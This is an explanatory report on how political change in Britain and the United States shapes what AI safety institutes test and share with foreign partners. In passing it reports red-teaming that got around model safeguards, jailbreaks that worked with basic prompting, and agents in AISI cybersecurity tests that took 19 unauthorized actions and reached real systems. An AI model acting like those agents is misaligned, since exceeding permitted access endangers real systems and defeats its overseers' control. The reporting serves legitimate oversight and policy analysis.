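# How Political Change Affects What AI Safety Institutes Share Internationally

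## What do AI safety institutes do, and what can they share?

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a body with a government mandate (the tasks and limits a government sets for it), that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The two most prominent are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia also have institutes, and a unit of the European Union's AI Office does similar work. All of them focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, most of which come from companies in the United States and China.

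AI models reach users almost everywhere, but only a few governments can examine them closely before release. Other governments want to know what the testers found. Sharing takes three forms, which accounts of the subject often merge: a company gives a model to an institute, an institute gives information to a foreign institute, or an institute publishes its findings. Different people control each form, and one can stop while the other two continue.

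### Origins and daily work

Britain launched its institute in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained why it was needed. The release of ChatGPT had taken ministers by surprise. The companies that built the most advanced systems also did most of the testing, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify their results. Some questions, such as whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a developer's choice to release a model.

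The United States announced its own institute at the same summit. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, expected the two institutes to work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue from the same period, connects the timing to the Collingridge dilemma. Governments do not know what a young technology will do, and by the time they find out, it is too entrenched to steer easily. A public testing body is a way to find out sooner, while the technology can still be steered.

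The institutes' daily work is mostly testing, which they call evaluation. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described four techniques in a paper on its approach. Researchers put fixed sets of questions to a model and compare its answers with those of other models. These tests are quick but shallow, and they help researchers decide where to look more closely. Specialists then spend time attacking the model and trying to break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Uplift studies measure how much more a model would help a malicious person with a harmful task than tools such as web search would. Agent tests give the model a browser or a database and measure what it can do with little supervision.

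In late 2024 most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year, and the established ones had 20 to 30 staff, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. AISI had a much larger budget of about £50 million and, as the AI Security Institute, now has over 100 technical staff. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

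### The information an institute may hold

Test standards are the least sensitive product of this work because they are written for outsiders. One example is the US institute's guidance on managing the misuse risk of "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could be used for harm as well as for ordinary purposes.

Testing software is almost as easy to share. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models. The AI Security Institute lists Inspect's main parts as tools for writing prompts, letting a model use other software, running conversations of several turns, and having one model grade another's answers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes now run their tests on Inspect. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute made more of its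 research software openly available.

AISI keeps the details of its test methods confidential because a developer who knows the exact questions can prepare a model to pass them. Those details would include the wording of the 101 microbiology questions that its researchers put to a series of language models. The scores on those questions could be public without spoiling the test, and they supported a forecast, which is another kind of information. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and AISI concluded that future models would probably be substantially more capable in such fields.

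Results differ a good deal depending on whether the institute obtains them before or after a model's release. After release, AISI compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI did not need any company to grant it access to the open models. Results from before release are scarcer and more valuable, because they concern a product that the public has not seen and the developer can still change. AISI obtained such results when it tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch.

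An institute may also hold incident reports, including reports on its own tests. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unauthorized actions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents crossed the boundaries of the test and reached real systems, though AISI identified no resulting harm. A foreign institute about to run similar tests would find the details useful.

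Institutes can also share access to models. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covered model access, joint testing, research findings and staff exchanges, according to the AI Security Institute's announcement. Access is more useful to a capable partner than any report, because the partner can run its own tests instead of trusting someone else's. Institutes also have less control over access than over anything else they share, because the models belong to the companies.

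### The path of one test result

The tests of Mythos and Fable show how an institute's results are passed on. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in which a member said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The member said that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch and said that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's computer security agency, to advise companies and regulators.

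Anthropic could have prevented all of this by withholding the models. Pre-release testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it available, depends on voluntary agreements in both Britain and the United States. AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. A company that agrees to testing can still limit what the testers see. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes between sending queries to a finished model and examining its inner workings or a version from before its final tuning. Testers who can only query the finished model may miss problems.

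The company's own government can also interrupt access. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews, and access returned after 17 days. By then, Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

Once AISI has the model, its own staff decide what to test and what the results mean. The institute cannot test everything, so it chooses models based on their estimated risk and how widely available they will be. It gives the developer feedback but does not guarantee its accuracy. At this point AISI may withhold a finding for scientific reasons, either because the evidence is too preliminary or because a full account would reveal the testing method.

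Ministers can also limit what an institute shares. An institute inside a government department answers to them, and they can keep even the existence of a test private. Britain's AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the move there in July 2026, when ministers broke up the science department that had housed the institute. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models under test. Some institutes in other countries are less closely tied to ministers. CSIS found that South Korea's is inside a government-funded research organisation and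 Singapore's is inside a university centre.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts as recipients of AISI's findings. Under its 2023 founding paper, AISI would share results with countries where companies will deploy the models, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Officials have to judge whether a partner can keep the material secret and whether a leak would help an attacker.

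Institutes also have to check whether they are allowed to share the information. Under a rule called originator control, which intelligence services have long used, anyone who receives information needs the supplier's consent to pass it on. If a company lets AISI test an unreleased model on the condition that the results stay with AISI, AISI needs the company's consent before it sends them to, say, the Japanese institute. If AISI attaches the same condition, the Japanese institute needs AISI's consent before it tells anyone else, including a third country with an urgent reason to know. The rule makes suppliers more willing to share, but it also lets each of them stop everyone further along the chain from passing the information on.

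AISI can also share results by publishing them. It aims to publish a selected portion and holds back proprietary, sensitive and security-related material, so the company's commercial interests and the state's security interests both affect what it publishes. A published finding is available to every foreign institute at once, friendly or not, and nobody can attach conditions to it afterwards.

The European Union is the main exception to reliance on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Office is a regulator that can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. These powers make information easier to obtain, but they do not determine what the office may send abroad. The OECD overview lists mismatched legal mandates among the obstacles to sharing.

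Britain may move some way in the same direction. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The proposals would also restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya are not on that list. If the limit came to cover AISI's test results, the institute could not share them with those countries, even if the law gave it more information.

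### The Network and its mission statement

Those four countries belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which governments set up to make sharing routine. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, and it took a new name in December 2025. Before the launch, institutes had cooperated mainly in pairs. CSIS argued that a wider group could avoid duplicating research and agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model".

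The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued that day covers four areas. Members plan to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". They plan to develop common best practices for testing, and this work "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". They plan to seek shared approaches to matters such as interpreting tests "where appropriate", and to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development "where appropriate". They plan to do all of this "in line with our mandates". The statement does not mention access to models or incident reports, although the OECD overview had described monitoring safety incidents as one of the Network's aims after governments first announced it in May 2024.

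The qualifier leaves nearly every practical decision to each government, including which results are relevant, which of the nine other members receive them, whether they receive them before or after a model's release, and whether the institute, the ministry or a security agency makes these choices. A member can share no results and still comply with the statement, which sets no deadline, requires no reasons for a refusal and creates no body to review one.

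Wording this loose is defensible. CSIS had warned a few weeks earlier that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. Where companies provide access voluntarily, a firm duty to pass results to nine other governments could also lead them to stop supplying models. But the loose wording also lets a government change what its institute has promised its partners by rewriting the institute's mandate, without anyone amending the statement.

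## How can an institute decide what to share?

The Network's mission statement leaves each member to decide what is "appropriate" to share. In 2025 Lara Thurnherr, an AI governance researcher, proposed a framework to help the British and American institutes make that decision. Both countries have frontier AI companies, so their institutes know things that most other members do not. She advised them to share some kinds of information with the whole Network, withhold others, and decide about the rest case by case, "according to domestic priorities".

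### Three classes of information

Thurnherr weighs three benefits of sharing against two main risks. Sharing can build consensus among governments about AI risks, trust between institutes, and capacity in institutes that lack the staff or access to do the work themselves. But AI companies may stop trusting an institute that passes on what they tell it, and leaked information may harm security.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) gives two examples of information that could do harm if leaked: details of a model's architecture, and an institute's techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. Testers need such techniques because a model that seems weak under simple questioning may do much better with careful prompting or extra tools. A rival developer could use the same techniques to get more out of its own models.

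An institute can then sort each kind of information by how much sharing it would help and how much risk it would create. Thurnherr calls the easiest cases "no brainers", and an institute should share them by default. Adan and colleagues adapted a list of low-risk items from her work before she published it. The list contains lessons from setting up an institute, standards for which models to test and for what, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident. An institute can share all of these without revealing anything about a particular company's model.

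Thurnherr's "gray area" covers information that an institute has to assess case by case, and whether to share it often depends on how detailed it is. She notes that a risk estimate or a forecast of future capabilities could damage the sharer's competitive position if it is specific enough. The sensitivity of test results also depends on detail. In 2023 AISI worked with the company Faculty AI to see how easily users could get around the safeguards of language models. Basic prompting succeeded immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. AISI published those findings without naming the models or printing the prompts. A foreign institute would need the prompts to repeat the test, but an attacker could use them too.

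The "high trust" class contains reports of cyber incidents, results from unreleased models, access to those models, and companies' proprietary information. Thurnherr would share these only within strong, trusting relationships. A government could therefore share a result with one close ally and still be right to withhold it from the Network.

Actual agreements between governments look broadly similar. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum in May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists information on emerging capabilities and risks, best practices for testing, and joint research. It does not mention unreleased models. The British and American institutes, which had a closer relationship, planned in 2024 to share information "across the breadth of their activities", according to the UK government's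 *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Both documents are short summaries, so they give only a rough idea of what the partners send each other.

### Why release changes the decision

Thurnherr puts the results of pre-release testing in the high-trust class only if the institute shares them before the model comes out. Suppose AISI finds in March that an unreleased model is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in common software, and the developer plans to launch it in May. If the result leaked in March, competitors would learn what the company is about to sell, criminals would learn what they will soon be able to use, and the company might never give AISI early access again. By June, any customer can test the model, so the company has much less to protect, and AISI could give a partner the result it had to guard in March.

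Unfortunately, delay makes sharing safer partly by making the result less useful. A foreign government that received it in March would have two months to warn its banks and hospitals, but one that received it in June would learn about the danger only after it had arrived.

Some findings become riskier to share once a model is released. A working method for getting around a model's safeguards is of little use to attackers who cannot access the model, but after launch they can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. For an open-weight model the danger may last longer, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. An institute would therefore do better to separate capability scores from attack methods than to treat "test results" as a single category. Thurnherr accepts the general point, saying that researchers should divide all her categories further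 and that results on some topics may be much more sensitive than others.

The distinction between released and unreleased models also appears in the 2024 British-American memorandum, in which the two countries promised at least one joint test of a "publicly accessible model". Their institutes later went further and tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release.

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, applied similar reasoning to AISI and the EU AI Office. They distinguish four levels of engagement. In collaboration, the two bodies work on a problem together. In coordination, they adjust their separate work so that it fits together and avoids duplication. In communication, they inform each other without expecting any change in response. Separation means that each acts alone. One kind of work can fall under several levels, as these examples from their proposals show:

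| Kind of work | Suitable for a partner | Better kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Joint tests of released models; shared testing tools | Tests that need sensitive information or special model access |
| Risk estimates | The estimates and the reasoning behind them | Estimates that rely on a company's proprietary data |
| Incident reports | Incidents reported to the domestic system | Highly sensitive cases, such as cyber incidents at AI companies |
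| Risk monitoring | Results of domestic monitoring | Sensitive risks that the monitoring uncovers |

Their main reason for separation is that sharing sensitive material with more people than necessary gives intruders more places to get at it. They would also drop a safe exchange if it took a lot of staff time and offered the other side little. Thurnherr's own framework leaves the demands on staff time for later research, along with two other drawbacks of sharing. Institutes that copy one another's methods could become too alike in their research and all miss the same problem, and early sharing could lock them into methods that turn out to be poor.

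### Priorities for the Network

Shortly before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues asked the broader question of what its members should work on together. They proposed choosing topics that are urgent and important for safety, that suit the institutes' technical skills, and on which joint work would achieve more than separate work. Standards, information sharing and evaluations met these criteria best.

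On standards, the paper focuses especially on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Institutes could test whether those precautions work and agree on what a serious framework should contain. The paper excludes the question of how much risk is acceptable from the Network's work because the answer depends more on values than on evidence.

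They wanted members to agree on formal channels for sharing information as well as on what to share. Members could share much of the material through informal contacts and bilateral agreements, but a more developed Network might have a central clearing house or rules for secure exchange. Their model was the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering and, they wrote, helps national financial intelligence units exchange information securely.

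Adan and colleagues would share evaluation methods with different institutes depending on the subject. The whole Network could improve general test methods together, but methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes that have suitable security and whose governments already share intelligence. Thurnherr's framework mostly classifies information, while Adan and colleagues also group the recipients. They suggested three tiers of membership. Core members would be established institutes that vote and have access to all shared resources, and in return they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would receive selected resources. Observers, who might include companies and academic institutions, would join particular projects.

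They advised against giving the whole Network pre-release access to models, although this would let more institutes run tests and spare companies from dealing with each one separately. The information was too sensitive to share widely, perhaps even among core members. Companies would probably want to choose who received it, especially since the EU AI Office, unlike most other members, is a regulator. The Network also could not make companies cooperate. Britain and the United States had more influence because the companies operated in their jurisdictions.

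All of this agrees closely with Thurnherr, but it comes from a small group of researchers who knew one another's work, so it supports her framework less than independent agreement would. Adan and colleagues took their list of shareable items from her, Guest and Araujo gave her feedback on her research, and Araujo also worked on *Looking Ahead*. The group's reasoning is plausible, but it does not show how often sharing leads to a leak or how many companies would withdraw because of it.

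### How politics enters the framework

Politics affects decisions under the framework most directly through the phrase "domestic priorities". Gray-area decisions depend on those priorities, and a government can change them without learning anything new about a model. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with AI companies to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the agreements also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". An institute with that task has more reason to consider whether sharing a result would help a foreign competitor.

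Governments also decide who counts as a competitor. Thurnherr's ratings cover effects on "AI leadership" as well as on security and company trust, so the same document can seem safe to send to an ally and risky to send to a rival. Some countries are both, such as France, which is an ally of the United States but is also home to Mistral, a competitor of American AI companies. An American official who thinks mainly about defence may therefore decide differently from one who thinks mainly about exports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that even competitors have a common interest in sharing certain safety information.

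Some differences between institutes reflect their governments' foreign policies. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while many EU countries signed it. AISI had a close bilateral relationship with its American counterpart, whereas the EU AI Office dealt with the Americans mainly through "technical dialogues" and the Network. Thurnherr and colleagues describe these as political decisions rather than scientific assessments.

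An institute's dependence on company goodwill is also partly political, because a legislature can reduce it. Where testing is voluntary, a company can punish unwelcome sharing without withdrawing altogether. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. A company worried about leaks could stop supplying those versions and still claim to be cooperating. The British-American memorandum allowed sharing only in accordance with "national laws and regulations, and contracts", which left room for the conditions that companies attach to their models.

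Thurnherr did her research in the summer of 2024, before the Network had met, and she expected parts of it to date quickly. She listed several conditions that were probably temporary:

- The British and American institutes might lose their information advantage.
- The Network might change its structure.
- Existing members might leave, and new institutes might join.
- Britain and the United States might give their institutes more power to compel companies to share information, which would make good relations with those companies less valuable.

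Each change would affect the decision differently. If the two leading institutes lost their advantage, they would have less to protect and more to gain from what others could share. A new member's computers and staff would be another possible source of leaks. A departing member would still know what it had already learned, whatever it had promised to do with the documents.

Some of these conditions have already changed. The Network now has a British coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the United States did not take part in the third joint test. Thurnherr urged institutes to monitor such factors continuously, but her framework does not specify who should do the monitoring, how often, or how large a change should lead an institute to reconsider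 what it shares.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how political change can reverse a decision. The formula and the figures are an illustration, and they do not come from Thurnherr or from any institute. Suppose that an institute shares a result if

$$B > [1-(1-p)^n]L + C + P$$

B is the benefit of sharing, p is the chance that any one recipient leaks the result, and n is the number of recipients. L is the loss if a leak occurs, C is the damage to company trust, and P is the political damage. The chance that one recipient keeps the secret is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

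Suppose an institute is considering sharing a pre-release result with one capable partner, and the benefit of sharing is 6. The chance of a leak (p) is 2% and the loss from a leak (L) would be 100, so the expected loss is 2. Lost company trust (C) adds another 2, and relations are good enough that P is zero. The institute shares the result because the benefit of 6 exceeds the total expected loss of 4.

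Now suppose the institute considers sharing the result with all nine other members of the Network. The benefit rises only to 15, because several of them lack the staff to act on the result. The chance of at least one leak rises to about 16.6%, which brings the total downside to about 18.6, so the institute doesn't share the result with the group. If better security cut each member's chance of a leak to 1.5%, the total downside would drop to about 14.7, just below the benefit, and sharing with the whole group would be justified.

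Then the institute's government and the partner's government get into a trade dispute. Ministers expect criticism if they hand over valuable information, so P rises from 0 to 5. This raises the cost of the bilateral exchange from 4 to 9, above the benefit of 6, and the exchange stops even though the model, the test and the partner's security haven't changed.

The table adds two cases in which the model is already public, so a leak would do less damage and L is 20 instead of 100. For simplicity, the benefit stays the same.

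| Case | Benefit | Total cost | Share? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One partner, before release, P = 0 | 6 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Nine partners, before release, P = 0 | 15 | 18.6 | No |
| One partner, before release, P = 5 | 6 | 9.0 | No |
| Nine partners, after release, P = 0 | 15 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Nine partners, after release, P = 5 | 15 | 10.3 | Yes |

With these figures, a political dispute can stop the more sensitive exchange while sharing about a released model continues. The benefit exceeds the other costs by nearly 10 for the released model but by only 2 for the sensitive exchange, so a smaller political cost is enough to stop the sensitive exchange.

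The formula has serious weaknesses. It assumes that leaks are independent, but all nine partners might store the result on the same vulnerable software. In the extreme case, where either every partner leaks or none does, the chance of a leak would be 2% for the whole group, the total cost would be 4, and the institute should share with everyone. The formula also gives every partner the same chance of leaking. If one of the nine had a 10% chance and the rest had 2%, the cost would rise from 18.6 to about 25.4, and the institute might do better to exclude that partner than to refuse the whole group. The cost in company trust is also unlikely to stay at 2 when the institute shares with nine partners instead of one.

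A more basic problem is that nobody can measure most of these values, such as trust between governments or the harm from a leak that might help someone make a weapon. If L were 50 instead of 100, the harm from sharing with nine partners before release would be about 10.3, and the answer would change from no to yes. An official who wanted a particular answer could easily choose numbers that produce it.

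A minister who wants to strengthen an alliance may favour sharing, which would make P negative. A minister can also forbid an exchange whatever its benefits, which leaves the institute with nothing to weigh. Political costs can also be hard to tell from security concerns. When the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI in September 2026, its stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That request concerned companies giving models to an institute, but a government could give the same reason for stopping its own institute from sending results abroad. Foreign partners would then have to guess whether the government had found a new security problem or changed its mind about them.

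## How do changes of government and mandate affect sharing?

Domestic politics can affect an AI safety institute in four ways. A government can rewrite the mandate, which changes what the staff study and whom they work for. It can change the budget or replace the people in charge, and an institute short of testers has less to share and nobody free to answer a partner's questions. It can move the institute to another part of government, so that different officials see findings first and decide who receives them. The government's leaders may also be known to dislike international bodies, and staff can respond to that without any formal instruction.

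A new government often changes several things about an institute at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected sharing. The United States and Britain make a useful comparison because they changed different things at different times. A new American administration rewrote its institute's mandate in June 2025, and the institute lost two directors in the spring and summer of 2026. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 without a change of government, and a new prime minister from the same party moved it to the centre of government 17 months later.

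### A new mandate for the American institute

The Biden administration's US AI Safety Institute worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its early work also included international cooperation, through its agreement with AISI and through the Network.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six groups of tasks. On national security, CAISI is to lead unclassified tests and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also to assess "adversary AI systems", including whether they contain backdoors, and to track how widely people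 adopt foreign AI. Its international task is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

The list does not mention allied institutes, the Network or sharing results abroad. It mentions other governments only as adversaries or regulators. This does not prohibit sharing, and CAISI has continued to work with AISI. But an official who wants to send a result to London cannot cite a line in the mandate that supports it.

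CAISI's task concerning foreign regulation probably matters most when it shares results with the EU AI Office, which can sanction developers. If CAISI sent the office a damaging result about an American model, the office might use it against an American company, and CAISI would have helped with the kind of regulation it is supposed to resist. Sending the same result to AISI does not raise this problem, because AISI is not a regulator. That could change if the British government gets the inspection powers it proposed in October 2026.

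The Commerce Department also expects CAISI to work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. These rules require a government licence before a technology is given to foreigners. CAISI's staff therefore have regular contact with officials whose job is to consider whether a foreigner should receive something at all.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented CAISI as a continuation of the old institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick had promised both that AI systems would meet national security standards and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these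 standards". Both observers were partly right. Testing for dangerous capabilities survived, as Nextgov also reported, but the stated purpose of the institute's work abroad was quite different.

By mid-October 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late September Trump had said that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so a foreign partner would have been wrong to treat the new name as a new mandate.

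The wording also leaves staff some freedom. Loss of human control over AI is not among the three examples of "demonstrable risks", but CAISI has published guidance on it, written with the National Security Agency (NSA), which does signals intelligence, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls by taking significant actions that nobody told them to take.

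### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Most institutes had roughly that much in late 2024, but the United States has far more frontier developers to test than most of their countries do.

CAISI has no permanent director. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still runs NIST, so he has less time than a full-time director would for a request from Tokyo or London. An acting head may also hesitate to approve a risky exchange that a successor would have to defend.

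Congress could make the institute more stable by writing its tasks into law. Lutnick replaced the old mandate with a press statement, but a later secretary would need Congress to remove a task listed in a statute. The statute would therefore protect work with foreign institutes if it listed that work. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee vote is only an early step towards passing the bill.

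The institute's place in government has also become less clear. It formally belongs to NIST, within the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

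The informality is itself a problem for foreign partners, because CAISI's staff may not be able to explain a refusal if a White House adviser discouraged the exchange in conversation. The partner may then conclude that the institute no longer trusts it. If a department's lawyers had blocked the exchange, the partner could at least ask which rule they applied. The Associated Press relied on anonymous sources for its account of the reporting line and did not report that anyone had used the line to stop an exchange.

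### American policy towards international bodies

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international rules on AI. It declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. At the United Nations in September 2026, it rejected global governance of AI.

On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives in Washington and presided over the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. He said there was a belief in "tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, IANS reported. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises, according to ABC News. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives foreign institutes no right to what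 companies disclose under it.

A government can reject global governance and still exchange test results, because sharing a result doesn't give an international body any say over what the country or its companies do. The Network may have become easier for the United States to accept when its members renamed it in December 2025 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute said the change reflected a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven work. The United States has been more willing to be associated with the Network's common methods than with its joint testing. NIST has publicised the Network's list of key practices and open questions in measurement, but the United States did not take part in the third joint test.

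### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain's Labour government also declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, and a few days later it turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

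Much of the earlier research continued. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute set out its technical work on misuse and loss of control, and in April it announced 20 grants under a programme with "safety" still in its title. It later published large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which is as much a social question as a security one. The mission on the institute's website still includes sharing findings with allies, whereas CAISI's list of tasks contains nothing similar.

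Dropping research on bias reduced what AISI could offer partners who care about it. The loss is probably modest, because university researchers can study bias in released models without secret knowledge or special access. They would find it much harder to replace AISI's work on chemical weapons or on the hacking skills of unreleased models, and the government kept that work.

### AISI at the centre of government

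AISI has worked under three prime ministers: Rishi Sunak, who founded it, Keir Starmer, whose government renamed it, and Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026. Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office within weeks. At the same time, the government announced that a new AI Taskforce, supported by the prime minister's adviser on AI, would direct AI strategy from the centre of government. On 30 November, AISI's website still listed the institute under the old science department.

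Some links are personal. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham is also creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

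This closeness could increase or reduce sharing. A prime minister who knows the institute's work can overrule a cautious department and send a warning to an ally the same day. He can also withhold a finding because it would embarrass him or upset a negotiation with Washington.

In the one clear public case so far, political change led to disclosure. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he asked the institute to publish the letter, which made it available to foreign institutes at the same time as the British public. The directors wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits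 Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

But the letter also supported a policy that Burnham announced that day. Publishing a finding that undermined his policy would be a harder test, and there is no public example of this.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could be an "honest broker" on technical questions because neither of the two AI superpowers created it. Its new position close to the prime minister may make this role harder, because foreign governments are likely to treat its reports partly as statements of British policy, even when the science is independent.

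### Burnham's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants governments to agree that:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
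- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The points about openness and independent checks mainly concern what companies tell governments and outside experts. They would give institutes more information but would not oblige them to share it with each other. Burnham made a separate offer that comes closer to sharing between institutes. He said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The offer does not specify which countries could use it, or whether they would see test results or only receive advice and tools.

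It also fits awkwardly with his government's October proposal to limit information sharing, which would exclude several G20 members, including Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. If the limit covered AISI's results, Burnham could offer those countries training and test software but not the findings they would probably value most.

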